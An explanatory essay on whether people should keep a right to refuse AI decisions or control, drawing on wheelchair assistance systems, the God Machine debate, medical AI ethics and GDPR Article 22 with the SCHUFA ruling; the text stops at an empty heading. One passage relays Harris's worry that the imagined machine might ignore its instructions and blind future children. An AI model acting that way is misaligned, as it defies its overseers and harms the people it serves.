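# Should people keep a right to opt out of AI control over their own actions?

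## What it means to opt out of AI control

A person opts out of AI control by refusing to let an AI system make decisions about them, act in their place or block what they are trying to do, and having a human decide or act instead. That human may be a bank employee or a judge, but is often the person opting out. The question of whether people should have this right arises wherever AI systems take over tasks that matter greatly to particular individuals, such as lending, hiring, welfare, driving and care.

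Many governments have endorsed a right of this kind on paper. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among its supporters. Much of this support is in ethics guidelines. The best-known binding version is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which covers some decisions made without meaningful human involvement. But in *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) surveyed the field and found no jurisdiction that had said precisely what the right entails. The right is hard to define partly because "AI control" and "opting out" can each mean several different things.

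### Deciding, acting and blocking

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her income, debts and payment history through an AI scoring system, which outputs a refusal, and the bank sends it to her without any employee opening her file. The system has made a decision about her that changes how an institution treats her, but she isn't doing anything when it runs. Huq expects machine decisions to be feasible where there are many cases and past data allow good predictions, including in welfare claims, hiring, bail and sentencing.

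A man in a self-driving car picks the destination, but the system steers, brakes and sets the speed. It does the driving he would otherwise do himself, rather than judging him.

In the third case, a wheelchair user pushes the joystick towards a kerb and the chair stops. The user has decided to move and is acting on that decision, but the machine blocks the action. LUCI, a kit of sensors and software sold by a company of the same name, does this for powered wheelchairs by capping the user's commands. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, a 2026 robotics paper by Loke, Goh and colleagues, describes how the kit divides the chair's surroundings into eight zones and calculates, ten times a second, the largest command it will pass to the motors in each. The user's push goes through in full on open ground but only in part near a wall or a drop.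 The company's own safety report (LUCI, 2021) ties the limit at kerbs to what the underlying chair can handle. Most chairs may go down a step of about 3 to 4 inches, and the kit tries to stop them at anything that would tip them over.

The line between blocking and acting can blur. Loke and colleagues added a program, REACT, that intervenes when LUCI is already heavily restricting the chair's movement. It compares 21 directions within a 120-degree cone around the one the user is pointing in, scores each for safety and for closeness to the user's own direction, and steers the chair in the best-scoring one. LUCI alone slows or stops a chair, but REACT may send it somewhere the user did not steer, which makes it more like the self-driving car. The difference seems to matter to at least some users. One participant with impaired sight rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, yet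 gave it the lowest score for how often he would do such tasks in his own surroundings. The researchers suspect that the frequent changes of direction disoriented him.

### Ways of refusing

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three proposed forms of the right: contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, opting out of AI decision-making in favour of a human, and excluding machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. All three concern decisions, so they suit the loan better than the car or the wheelchair. Those two cases call for a fourth form, manual override, which is the power of the person at the controls to cancel or overrule a machine's action as it happens.

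| Form | The loan | The car | The wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in advance | The applicant asks for a loan officer from the start | The owner drives with the automation off | The user switches the assistance off altogether |
| Human review | An employee with power to change the refusal looks at it again | Too late for that journey | Too late for that kerb |
| Manual override | None, since the applicant has no controls | The driver takes the wheel | The user presses a button and drives on |
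| Exclusion | The law forbids machines to refuse loans | The law forbids self-driving cars | The law forbids chairs that block their users |

Human review works only where someone can still undo the decision. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One person took the trouble to look into the result and found the mistake. The reviewer also needs authority to change the outcome, because an employee who can only read out the refusal can't help the applicant.

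A person who overrides a machine leaves it in charge the rest of the time. The override button on a LUCI wheelchair suspends the assistance for 20 seconds. LUCI encourages people to use it, for instance to push a door open with the footplate or to jam the chair against a surface for a safe transfer. The button also lets users correct the machine's mistakes. Based on its own tests, LUCI puts the rate of false alarms, where an experienced user has to override although there is no real obstacle, at about 4%. Users can go further and refuse the assistance in advance by turning the kit off. LUCI promises that the chair then runs as if the kit had never been installed.

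Loke and colleagues let each participant choose between a plain on-off switch, which keeps REACT off until the user turns it back on, and a mode they labelled "opt-out", in which REACT is on by default and pressing a button suspends it for 30 seconds. That label can mislead. The second mode is really an override, because the user has to keep pressing the button to keep REACT off.

Exclusion differs from the other forms because it gives individuals no choice. *AllotNet* (2026), for example, presents a system for ranking households that need humanitarian aid. The system may build a queue for human staff to review, but under its governing rule "it may not reject anyone on its own." A household that would prefer a quick refusal from a machine, so that it could look for help elsewhere, still has to wait for a human. But an exclusion also protects people who would never have thought to object to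 a machine's decision.

All four forms depend on being able to tell a human's decision from a machine's. *The right to human decision* warns that the difference is not always clear and that hybrids of human and AI decision-makers will make it less so. Huq argues that disputes about a human decision are about when humans get involved, since people also help design and deploy the machine. At the bank, somebody chose the data and the cut-off score long before the woman applied, but no human looks at her particular case.

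### What a right adds to a preference

Huq reports that a US nurses' union has run a campaign urging patients to demand human medical judgement instead of technological assessment. Such a demand expresses a preference, which the hospital may ignore. If the patient had a right to human judgement, someone would have to act on the demand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the standard analysis of rights, which comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). A person has a *claim* that someone else do something if and only if that other person has a duty to the claimant to do it. A *privilege* is weaker. A person has a privilege to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A *power* is the ability to change one's own or other people's claims, duties and privileges. An *immunity* protects its holder's claims, duties and privileges from being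 changed by someone else.

A right to refuse the bank's system is mainly a claim, together with a power to invoke it. Once the woman says she wants a human, the bank has a new duty to provide one. Philosophers call this a positive right, an entitlement to a good or service that somebody has to supply. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) illustrates this with an insurance customer, Jane, and an insurer, John. John can satisfy Jane's interests by running a telephone line on which she can ask a human to reconsider an automated decision. He then has to staff the line, and may well pass the cost on to his customers, including those who never use it.

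A driving licence gives its holder a privilege, meaning that the holder has no duty not to drive. It doesn't oblige anyone to build cars with steering wheels, and the legislature that granted the privilege could withdraw it. Someone who wants a lasting right to drive by hand is therefore asking for an immunity against that withdrawal, and perhaps for a claim on carmakers too. The wheelchair user needs a claim requiring the manufacturer to fit an override, and another requiring carers and clinics to leave it working.

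### Autonomy, paternalism and harm to others

Much of the argument over opting out is about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes autonomy as governing oneself by one's own reasons and motives, rather than ones imposed by manipulation. Freedom, by contrast, is roughly the ability to act without constraint. The stopped wheelchair takes away its user's freedom to cross this kerb now, but leaves the user's values and plans unchanged.

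Autonomy does not require doing everything by hand. A man who lets the car drive because he would rather read governs himself as fully as one who insists on driving. For *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives*, Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014) interviewed 12 wheelchair users and four caregivers in Montreal after showing them a short video of a prototype intelligent chair. A 25-year-old woman said her own control was very good and she would find it hard to trust a machine's reflexes over it. A 22-year-old man thought the chair would react to an obstacle faster than he could. They had only watched a video, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would get on with the chair. But both were applying their own standards to their own situation, and a right to opt out would leave each of them free to choose.

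The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, happens without their consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will benefit them. A user who bought the wheelchair kit and can press the button has arguably agreed to the occasional stop. If a clinic fits the kit against the user's wishes and disables the button, the stop at the kerb becomes paternalistic. The label fits less well if the clinic is also worried about pedestrians, because the user's benefit is then not its only reason.

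The kerb example closely resembles the philosopher John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. A chair that halts at the kerb and then obeys the override acts much as a soft paternalist would.

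Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic statement of what is now called the harm principle. Under this principle, society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. His own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though others may argue and plead with him. The principle does not apply to children.

Mill himself raises the objection that nobody lives in isolation and that people who ruin themselves usually harm others too. He accepts this, but argues that society can tolerate diffuse and indirect harms for the sake of freedom, and that its authority begins with "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to somebody else. If an extravagant man cannot pay his debts, Mill would punish him for failing his creditors, not for the extravagance.

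Mill's "definite risk" is close to what later writers call third-party risk, the chance that one person's choice will harm others. Almost every action carries a little of this risk, so banning it entirely would forbid nearly all activity. Any workable rule has to depend on how large the risk is, who bears it and what they get in return.

### Who bears the risk of a refusal

When the loan applicant insists on a human officer, she is the main person who stands to lose, because the officer may be slower or harsher than the AI system. The bank pays for the officer's time, but this endangers no one. If she defaults, the bank's loss comes from the borrowing, whoever approved the loan. Her refusal to use the system would harm other people only if human officers judged so much worse than the system that the losses spread to other borrowers.

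A wheelchair user who overrides the stop mainly risks injuring themselves. According to Loke and colleagues, most accidents with powered wheelchairs are tips, falls and collisions. But the incidents that Kairy and colleagues collected include hitting people as well as falling off a kerb, and one of the four participants in the REACT study said he worried about hurting others.

The consequences of refusing also depend on who refuses. Loke and colleagues counted safety incidents for three users who drove a series of tasks in a hospital. The most skilled user had three incidents with LUCI and three without it, while the least skilled had four with it and 33 without it. Three people are too few to generalise from, and one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes LUCI, but such a wide gap suggests that opting out could make little difference to one person and be dangerous for another.

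Switching off a car's automation mostly affects other people. The driver shares any danger he adds with his passengers, people in other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, most of whom had no say in his choice. These other people make up most of those put at greater risk if he drives worse than the system would have, but they also benefit if he drives better.

The setting can change who is at risk in any of these cases. A driver on an empty private track endangers only himself, while someone using a wheelchair at full speed in a crowded station mostly endangers other people.

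### Four positions

Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* argues for a general right to refuse AI control over one's life and have a human decide or act instead. Opponents of such a right, including Huq and Lobel (2024) in *Automation Rights*, see no good general case for requiring a human where automation works well. A third view grants the right but limits it where refusal would put too much risk on other people, similar to the "direct threat" test in US disability law. A fourth view would protect people through collective safeguards on AI systems instead of individual opt-outs. Adam-Prassl (2026) points in this direction in *The Right to a Human Decision*, which concludes that the right has failed and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

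## The case for a general right to act and be judged without AI

People have an obvious reason to refuse an AI system that makes bad decisions. A general right must also cover the harder case, where the system is good at its job and the person refusing it will probably do worse alone. Much of the philosophical argument about that case concerns an imaginary computer that works exactly as its designers intended. The people who imagined it thought such a machine would be worth having, and their critics have used it to work out what people would lose.

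### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a world in 2050 where scientists have altered people's neurons so that a worldwide network can read and change the activity of each neuron. The network connects to the God Machine, a self-improving computer that monitors everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

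When someone intends to commit murder and will certainly do it, the machine changes his mind. He experiences this as an ordinary change of heart and credits his good moral education. The machine ignores minor wrongs such as small lies. People in the story disagree about whether it should also stop adultery and cheating in exams. The machine itself settles the question by blocking only acts that would send someone to prison, and the prisons close. Everyone remains free to act well for their own reasons and to commit wrongs that don't carry a prison sentence.

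In the story, the machine monitors everybody. Some people who prize complete freedom take extra moral training and therapy to rid themselves of bad intentions, so that it never has cause to intervene, but it still watches them. Savulescu and Persson then consider letting people choose whether to be connected. They think an adult who joins voluntarily keeps his autonomy, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Children could be connected from the start and decide as adults whether to leave. But few criminals would volunteer, so ending serious crime would mean connecting some adults against their will. Savulescu and Persson accept that this would override those people's autonomy but think Mill's harm principle would justify it. So they can offer an opt-out to people who would never commit a serious crime, but not to everyone who would.

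### The freedom to fall

Savulescu and Persson were replying to the philosopher John Harris. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) argued that the only reliable ways to make people morally better are upbringing, education and improving their general ability to think. Harris feared that techniques aimed directly at moral behaviour would take away the "freedom to fall". The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thought the ability to do right has no moral worth in someone who could not have done wrong.

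As an argument for an opt-out, the objection runs as follows:

1. An action is my own, in the sense that earns me praise or blame, only if I could have done otherwise.
2. Under a machine that blocks every serious wrong, I could not have done otherwise when I refrain from one.
3. So my refraining is not my own action.
4. People have a right to be the authors of their actions, so they have a right to refuse the machine.

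Persson and Savulescu (2016) reject the first premise in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They borrow an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose your brain contains a mechanism that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You think the matter over and decide rightly, so the mechanism stays idle. You could not have decided otherwise, but you decided for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve the same praise.

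Harris had compared this to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked, where you are plainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu change the example so that you have no idea whether the door is locked and could check, but don't bother because you want to stay. They argue that it would be odd if whether you stayed freely depended on a lock that you freely chose not to check.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answered with examples of losses of freedom that nobody notices. The authorities cancel a man's passport without telling him, and he never happens to travel. A seriously ill woman stores painkillers in case she one day wants to end her life, and the machine swaps them for sugar pills. The machine erases Harris's own knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. Harris thinks each person has lost something, even if they die without finding out. He also cites John Locke, whose locked-room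 example is the model for Frankfurt's. Locke thought the man in the room stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave.

Locke's distinction suggests that both sides are partly right. Whether someone deserves praise seems to depend on why they acted, and a mechanism that did nothing is not part of the reason. That counts against the first premise, although Harris is right that philosophers still dispute it. His own examples concern a different question, whether an option can be worth having if nobody uses it, and I find it hard to deny that it can.

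A different argument for an opt-out is that people have an interest in keeping their options open, and the machine closes some of them. The strength of this argument depends on the option. The passport and the pills protect choices that most people would say belong to the traveller and the patient. The argument is weaker for murder. Persson and Savulescu deny that a right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities, and they think the freedom to do so is worth almost nothing compared with the harm to the victims. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this literature, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia making a similar point: "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom." Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, also thinks that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to fall matters more than people behaving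 well.

Harris also objected that nobody would learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion, and that no lesson from torture or murder is worth the harm. The reply works because their machine blocks so few acts. An AI system that stopped people from making bad purchases, taking unwise jobs or steering a wheelchair over rough ground would block the mistakes people ordinarily learn from.

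The authorship argument does hold for anyone the machine overrides. Savulescu and Persson concede that it replaces such people's intentions with its own. The man whose mind it changed did not decide to spare his victim, much as a wheelchair user does not choose a direction that the software picked. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* adds that nobody under the machine could justifiably praise themselves or anyone else for refraining from a terrible act. The secrecy seems to matter here, because people living under the God Machine would never know whether it had intervened. Readers of Frankfurt's example know that the mechanism stayed idle, and a wheelchair user whose chair stops at a kerb knows what stopped it.

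### Power that nobody uses

Harris likened life under the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it is closer to living under laws, which restrict people without enslaving them. They admit one difference, which is that a person can break a law and take the punishment but cannot do what the machine blocks.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), the philosopher Robert Sparrow had already given the slavery comparison a firmer basis. He argued that freedom is partly a relation between people, so it depends on who has power over someone as well as on which actions are open to them. Sparrow drew on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who describes a slave whose kind master could wreck any of the slave's plans but never interferes. Most people would still call the slave unfree. Pettit's explanation is domination, which means being subject to someone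 else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

Sparrow's argument can be set out in three steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A machine that can rewrite anyone's intentions, or whoever controls it, dominates everyone connected to it.
3. So everyone connected to it is unfree, including the people it never touches.

The second premise depends on what the machine could do. Savulescu and Persson's machine acts only against serious crimes, but Sparrow points out that the same techniques could control people's motives in general. The limits on its use could end at any time, just as the master's kindness could. The argument does not rely on anyone deserving praise, so Frankfurt's example does not affect it.

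Ordinary cases of AI control differ in how much power they give one party over another. A kit that can only slow a wheelchair near an obstacle gives its maker little power over the user. If the maker could also remotely confine the chair to one building, it would have much more power over the user, even if it never did so. A lender that alone decides who can buy a house in a town has more power over applicants than one of twenty lenders using the same software.

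Sparrow also distinguishes teaching a child morality from altering a brain directly. A teacher uses language and has to be ready to justify what they teach, and to change their mind if the pupil answers well, whereas someone who alters a brain treats its owner as an object and has to consider only whether the technique works. This suggests a reason to want a human judge as well as manual control, because an applicant can argue with a loan officer, though this applies only if the officer has to listen and can change the decision.

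Democratic control might keep a machine from dominating people. For Pettit, a government need not dominate its citizens if they control how it interferes and can contest what it does. Persson and Savulescu propose similar control over the God Machine. An elected assembly would regularly review the machine and could reclassify borderline acts, for instance by forbidding one that had become common. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people against their will, would stay permanently on a black list, and others would stay permanently on a white list. The machine would stop assembly members who were about to change either list. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, and defend it by pointing to Hitler's rise in 1933.

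The assembly would have real control over borderline acts, but the machine would control the assembly on matters covered by the two permanent lists. Many constitutions also put some rules out of reach of a simple majority, but legislators can still argue against those rules in public, and courts have to give reasons for striking down what they pass. Under the God Machine, a legislator would lose the thought of arguing against a rule. If the machine misread one of the lists, it might be changing the minds of the people best placed to correct it.

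Ordinary citizens would have a similar problem, since they cannot appeal against an intervention they never notice. Harris raises the deeper worry that a machine clever enough for the job would have to think for itself and might not follow its instructions. He imagines it concluding that what people see leads them into temptation, and making every future child blind. The example is extreme, but an assembly's vote would have little effect unless the machine obeyed it.

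A less ambitious system could avoid most of these problems by following published rules, telling people when it had blocked them, letting them appeal to a human, and letting elected officials switch it off. Such a system might not dominate anyone, even if nobody could opt out. Democracies already don't let people opt out of laws against burglary. So the argument from domination supports checks on whoever runs the system at least as much as it supports an individual right to opt out.

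Sparrow replies that even a programme with majority support would impose the majority's moral views on the minority. Most laws do this too, so the objection is stronger where people reasonably disagree about how to live than where nearly everyone agrees, as on murder. He also doubts that governments could be trusted with such technology, which an authoritarian regime could use to make people docile. He suspects that any country with institutions strong enough to prevent this could probably solve its problems without the machine. Domination gives the strongest reason for an opt-out where institutions are weak, because an individual's power to leave may be the only check available.

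### A right to choose badly

A defender of opt-outs can accept that the controls are good and that the machine chooses better, and still say that people have a right to choose badly. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended the general idea in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends the money on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. The winner acts wrongly, but nobody else may seize the money to correct the wrong.

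In Hohfeld's terms, a person can have a right to do something wrong without contradiction, because a claim against interference concerns what other people may do. The winner has that claim, but he lacks the moral privilege of spending everything on himself, since he has a duty to be more generous. Other people may criticise him or plead with him, as Mill would have allowed, but they may not force him.

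Waldron defends such rights by arguing that rights protect choices that shape a person's life, such as whom to marry or which causes to support, and that people can get these choices badly wrong. If a right protected only the correct option, the person would have nothing to choose, and a right that covered only trivial choices would hardly be worth having.

The argument is that people have a right to decide which risks to run in their own lives. That right protects poor choices as well as good ones, so the fact that an AI system would choose better is not enough to justify imposing it. For example, a wheelchair user who turns off the AI assistance out of irritation may be making a mistake. His family can tell him so, but they have no right to disable the switch.

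Many arguments against opting out start from the machine's better results, and a right to do wrong answers them directly. But it doesn't cover every refusal. People endangered by a bad driver have claims of their own, so this right cannot settle whether cars should make some kinds of law-breaking impossible. It also doesn't help the loan applicant much. She has a right to run her own life unwisely, but the bank is deciding what to do with its own money, and she would need some other reason to tell it how to decide.

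### Refusing AI in medicine

Medical diagnosis falls between these cases. A doctor or a machine makes the judgement, but the patient's body and treatment are at stake, and patients already have a right to refuse treatment. Since 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients should be able to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. If a patient did so, a physician would have to make the diagnosis and draw up the plan, but the patient could not insist on a hospital free of AI equipment.

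They gave three grounds. Physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, and patients may lose that help if a machine plans the treatment. AI systems can be biased, and it can be hard to see how they reached a result. Patients may also have rational concerns about how AI in health care will affect society.

The argument about values seems strongest where treatments involve trade-offs, such as a longer life against a more comfortable one, and weaker where the task is to spot a fracture on an X-ray. AI bias can also be serious. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) cites a racially biased algorithm widely used in health care. Correcting it would have raised the share of black patients in a programme of extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. But physicians can be biased and hard to question too, so the case against AI on these points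 depends on how the two compare, and it could weaken as AI systems improve.

A patient concerned about society might refuse an AI system even while accepting that it is more accurate, much as a conscientious objector might refuse to fight in a war that his country will win. By 2023 Ploug and Holm thought such concern was the best justification for the right, which they now saw as protecting the patient as a political actor. But they required the patient's concerns to be rational and to meet the standard of public reason, which roughly means that fellow citizens with different beliefs could recognise them as reasons.

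In 2020, a sympathetic critic of the original argument accepted the right but rejected its rationale. The critic objected that if only rational interests count, somebody has to judge each patient's ideology or religion, and proposed basing the right on individual autonomy and respect for a plural society instead. This seems a better foundation for a general right, since patients can normally refuse other treatments without having their reasons judged. It also fits Waldron's argument, because a right to refuse only for good reasons would not protect mistakes.

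The same critic would limit the right in at least three situations: where honouring it would make a physician cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, where it would cost too much, and where it would deprive other patients of adequate care.

Ploug and Holm have since found weaknesses in a bare right to refuse. A patient who refuses can avoid the effects of a faulty diagnosis but cannot correct the fault, and also gives up the AI system's benefits. As those benefits grow, more people may consent out of habit to get them, leaving few who use the right.

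They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, meaning an independent assessment of the diagnosis or treatment plan. Another independent AI system might provide this instead of a physician. An AI second opinion could help in emergencies, when there is usually no time to find a second doctor and staff under pressure are more likely to defer to a machine. The patient would keep the benefits of AI and gain some protection against its errors.

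For someone who wants the right diagnosis, a second opinion may well be better than refusing AI. But it doesn't help a patient who objects to AI as such, or who wants to talk through a frightening choice with another person. The two rights serve different interests, and Holm still defends both. Holm (2024) listed the right to a second opinion alongside a right to refuse AI and receive "human only" care in slides for a talk in Basel. In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues again called for patients' rights over AI. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, these include rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent.

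### Who owes the human alternative

A patient's right to refuse an AI diagnosis means that nobody may impose one, but it doesn't follow that a physician must provide a different diagnosis or that taxpayers must pay for it. This is the main difficulty for a general right. Most of the arguments above show, at best, that others should not interfere, and a claim to be left alone is much easier to justify than a claim on someone else's time.

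A right to opt out of AI control requires the least of other people when someone wants to act for themselves. A wheelchair user who switches off the assistance does the steering, so nobody else is needed to replace the AI, and other people only have to leave the switch alone. Fitting a switch costs something, but far less than employing a person to do the machine's job. The argument still has limits. It applies to a law against manual driving, which interferes with drivers, but not to a company that sells cars without steering wheels, since the company is only declining to make what some drivers want.

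A defender of the right to be judged by a human needs an extra premise, and the most promising one is that people were already entitled to the service. Suppose a public health system owes its patients a diagnosis. If it offers diagnosis only through AI, a patient with a right to refuse AI must give up either that right or the care. To avoid forcing that choice, the system has to offer diagnosis by a human. This obligation comes from its existing duty to provide care, and the patient's refusal affects only how the system must fulfill that duty.

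This reasoning applies to public health care, welfare and the courts, where the state owes people a service or a hearing. It is much weaker for the bank, which owes nobody a loan. An applicant who dislikes one lender's system can try another. If every lender used the same system, or one lender controlled the market, she would have no alternative, and the argument from domination would give her a better claim to a human decision.

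Cost remains a problem even where the duty exists. Ploug and Holm think the health system should bear most of the duty to provide second opinions, and should set criteria for funding them, such as how much the decision matters to treatment and how likely the AI system is to be wrong. A second opinion from software may be cheap, but a physician's time is expensive. A hospital would have to keep some physicians in practice at diagnosing without AI, even if only a few patients a month asked for them. Charging those patients the difference would spare everyone else the expense, but then only people with money could use the right. If the public pays instead, that money can't be spent on other patients, who have just as good a claim to care.

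The case for a right to act without AI is stronger than the case for a right to be judged without it, at least where the person acting puts only themselves at risk. A person can have a right to a human judge only if they are already entitled to the service, and the extent of that right depends on what others would lose by paying for it. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR* (2024), an article in the *Medical Law Review*, patients have not traditionally had a right to refuse automated medical decisions, and the EU's AI Act doesn't add one, so European patients have to look for it in data-protection law.

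## How data-protection law lets people refuse automated decisions

Data-protection law applies to AI control only when an organisation uses personal data to make a decision about someone. It can help the loan applicant and, occasionally, the patient, but it offers little to the wheelchair user or the driver, who need a manual override. European legislators have written rules on automated decisions since the 1970s, and courts and regulators have applied them to credit scores, a phone contract and a ride-hailing app.

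### From a French ban to a European right

France passed its data-protection law on 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Both bans applied whether or not anyone objected. If an organisation relied on automated results against someone, Article 3 let that person find out and contest the information and reasoning behind them.

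The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned the ban into a right. Article 15 required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. The directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by a law with safeguards. Under the contract exception, a company that granted a customer's request for a contract didn't have to provide any further safeguards. If it refused the request, it had to protect the customer's interests, for example by letting them give their point of view.

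The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Under Article 22, people have the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The GDPR dropped the special treatment of favourable decisions and added explicit consent as a third exception. It also explicitly let people demand human intervention, which the directive had not done.

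### Which decisions count

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so its scope depends on how much human involvement is enough to exclude a decision. The EU's data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must actually consider the relevant data. An employee who routinely passes on whatever the system produces doesn't count as human involvement.

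The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly in 2023, in a lawsuit drivers brought against Uber. The company argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud findings before it closed the drivers' accounts. The court was not convinced that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

A doctor who decides on a diagnosis after checking the AI's answer against her own examination has made a human decision, even if the AI heavily influenced her. Most AI-assisted medicine therefore falls outside Article 22. A bank can also keep its decisions outside Article 22 by giving every file to an employee with real power to change the result. The article does not require that employee to judge well, or better than the software.

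The decision must also have a legal effect or a similarly significant one. The guidelines give cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing citizenship as examples of legal effects. Decisions about credit, jobs, health care and education can be similarly significant. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the loan case clearly qualifies. Most targeted advertising does not, although the authorities thought it might if a company repeatedly aimed adverts for high-interest loans at people in financial difficulty.

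### Three exceptions and what they leave

An organisation may still take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person's position differs a good deal across these three cases.

| Exception | Refusal in advance | Human review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | No, except by giving up the contract | Yes |
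| Authorised by law | Only if that law allows it | Only if that law provides it |
| Explicit consent | Yes, by withholding consent | Yes |

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company cannot rely on it if an effective and less intrusive method is available. The authorities suggest that an employer might qualify if it receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot realistically read them all. A bank that already employs loan officers would find it harder to show that it needs a machine to make the final decision.

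The exception for legal authorisation gives governments more freedom to automate decisions than companies have. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but these need not include a human reviewer. A legislature could therefore allow tax or benefit decisions to be automated without human review if the law provided other safeguards.

The consent exception comes closest to an opt-out in advance, because a person can refuse an automated decision by withholding consent. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person can give it freely and withdraw it later. A bank that told applicants to accept the algorithm or go without a loan would struggle to show that they had agreed freely. In practice, it needs to offer a human alternative, so this exception is hard to use for a company that wants to automate everything.

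A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify a solely automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Solely automated decisions may use it only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

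### A ban or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans solely automated decisions, with some exceptions, or only gives people a right to object to them. If it is a ban, a company must have its justification ready before it runs the system. If it is a right to object, the company may automate freely until somebody objects. The difference matters a great deal because many people never learn that a machine decided their case.

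The wording gives some support to the second reading. Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after a general right to object to data processing. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni, who defended this reading in 2021, also pointed to a directive on police data that the EU adopted at the same time. That directive explicitly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions, which suggests that the legislators would have worded Article 22 as a ban if they had intended one.

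The data-protection authorities preferred the first reading, that automated decisions are banned unless an exception applies. They noted that the GDPR's preamble describes such decisions as allowed in the listed cases, which suggests that they are not allowed otherwise. The consent exception also supports this reading. If companies could automate decisions until someone objected, they would need consent only to stop people from objecting later, which would be a strange purpose for the exception.

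The EU's Court of Justice settled in December 2023, in its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if a person does not invoke it. In Hohfeld's terms, the bank has a duty from the start, and the applicant does not need to exercise a power to create it. So the best-known "right to refuse" in data-protection law is first a ban, and it gives people a choice or human review only where an exception applies.

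### When a credit score is itself a decision

A bank that refuses a loan has clearly made a decision. But lenders often buy their scores from a credit agency, and each firm can then say the other is responsible. The agency has not refused anyone a loan, and a bank employee may have looked at the score before the bank sent the refusal.

The applicant in the SCHUFA case, whom the court papers call OQ, was in roughly that position. A lender had turned OQ down after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed OQ's score and explained in outline how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it merely informed its clients, who made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

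The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. It also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the agency had worked it out.

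The ruling stops companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting the work between them, but it applies only when the lender draws strongly on the score. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several may not do so, and an applicant can rarely tell whether it does. Sending someone to the agency for a human decision is also awkward, because its staff can correct the data or reconsider the score but have no authority to grant the loan.

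### What an explanation has to contain

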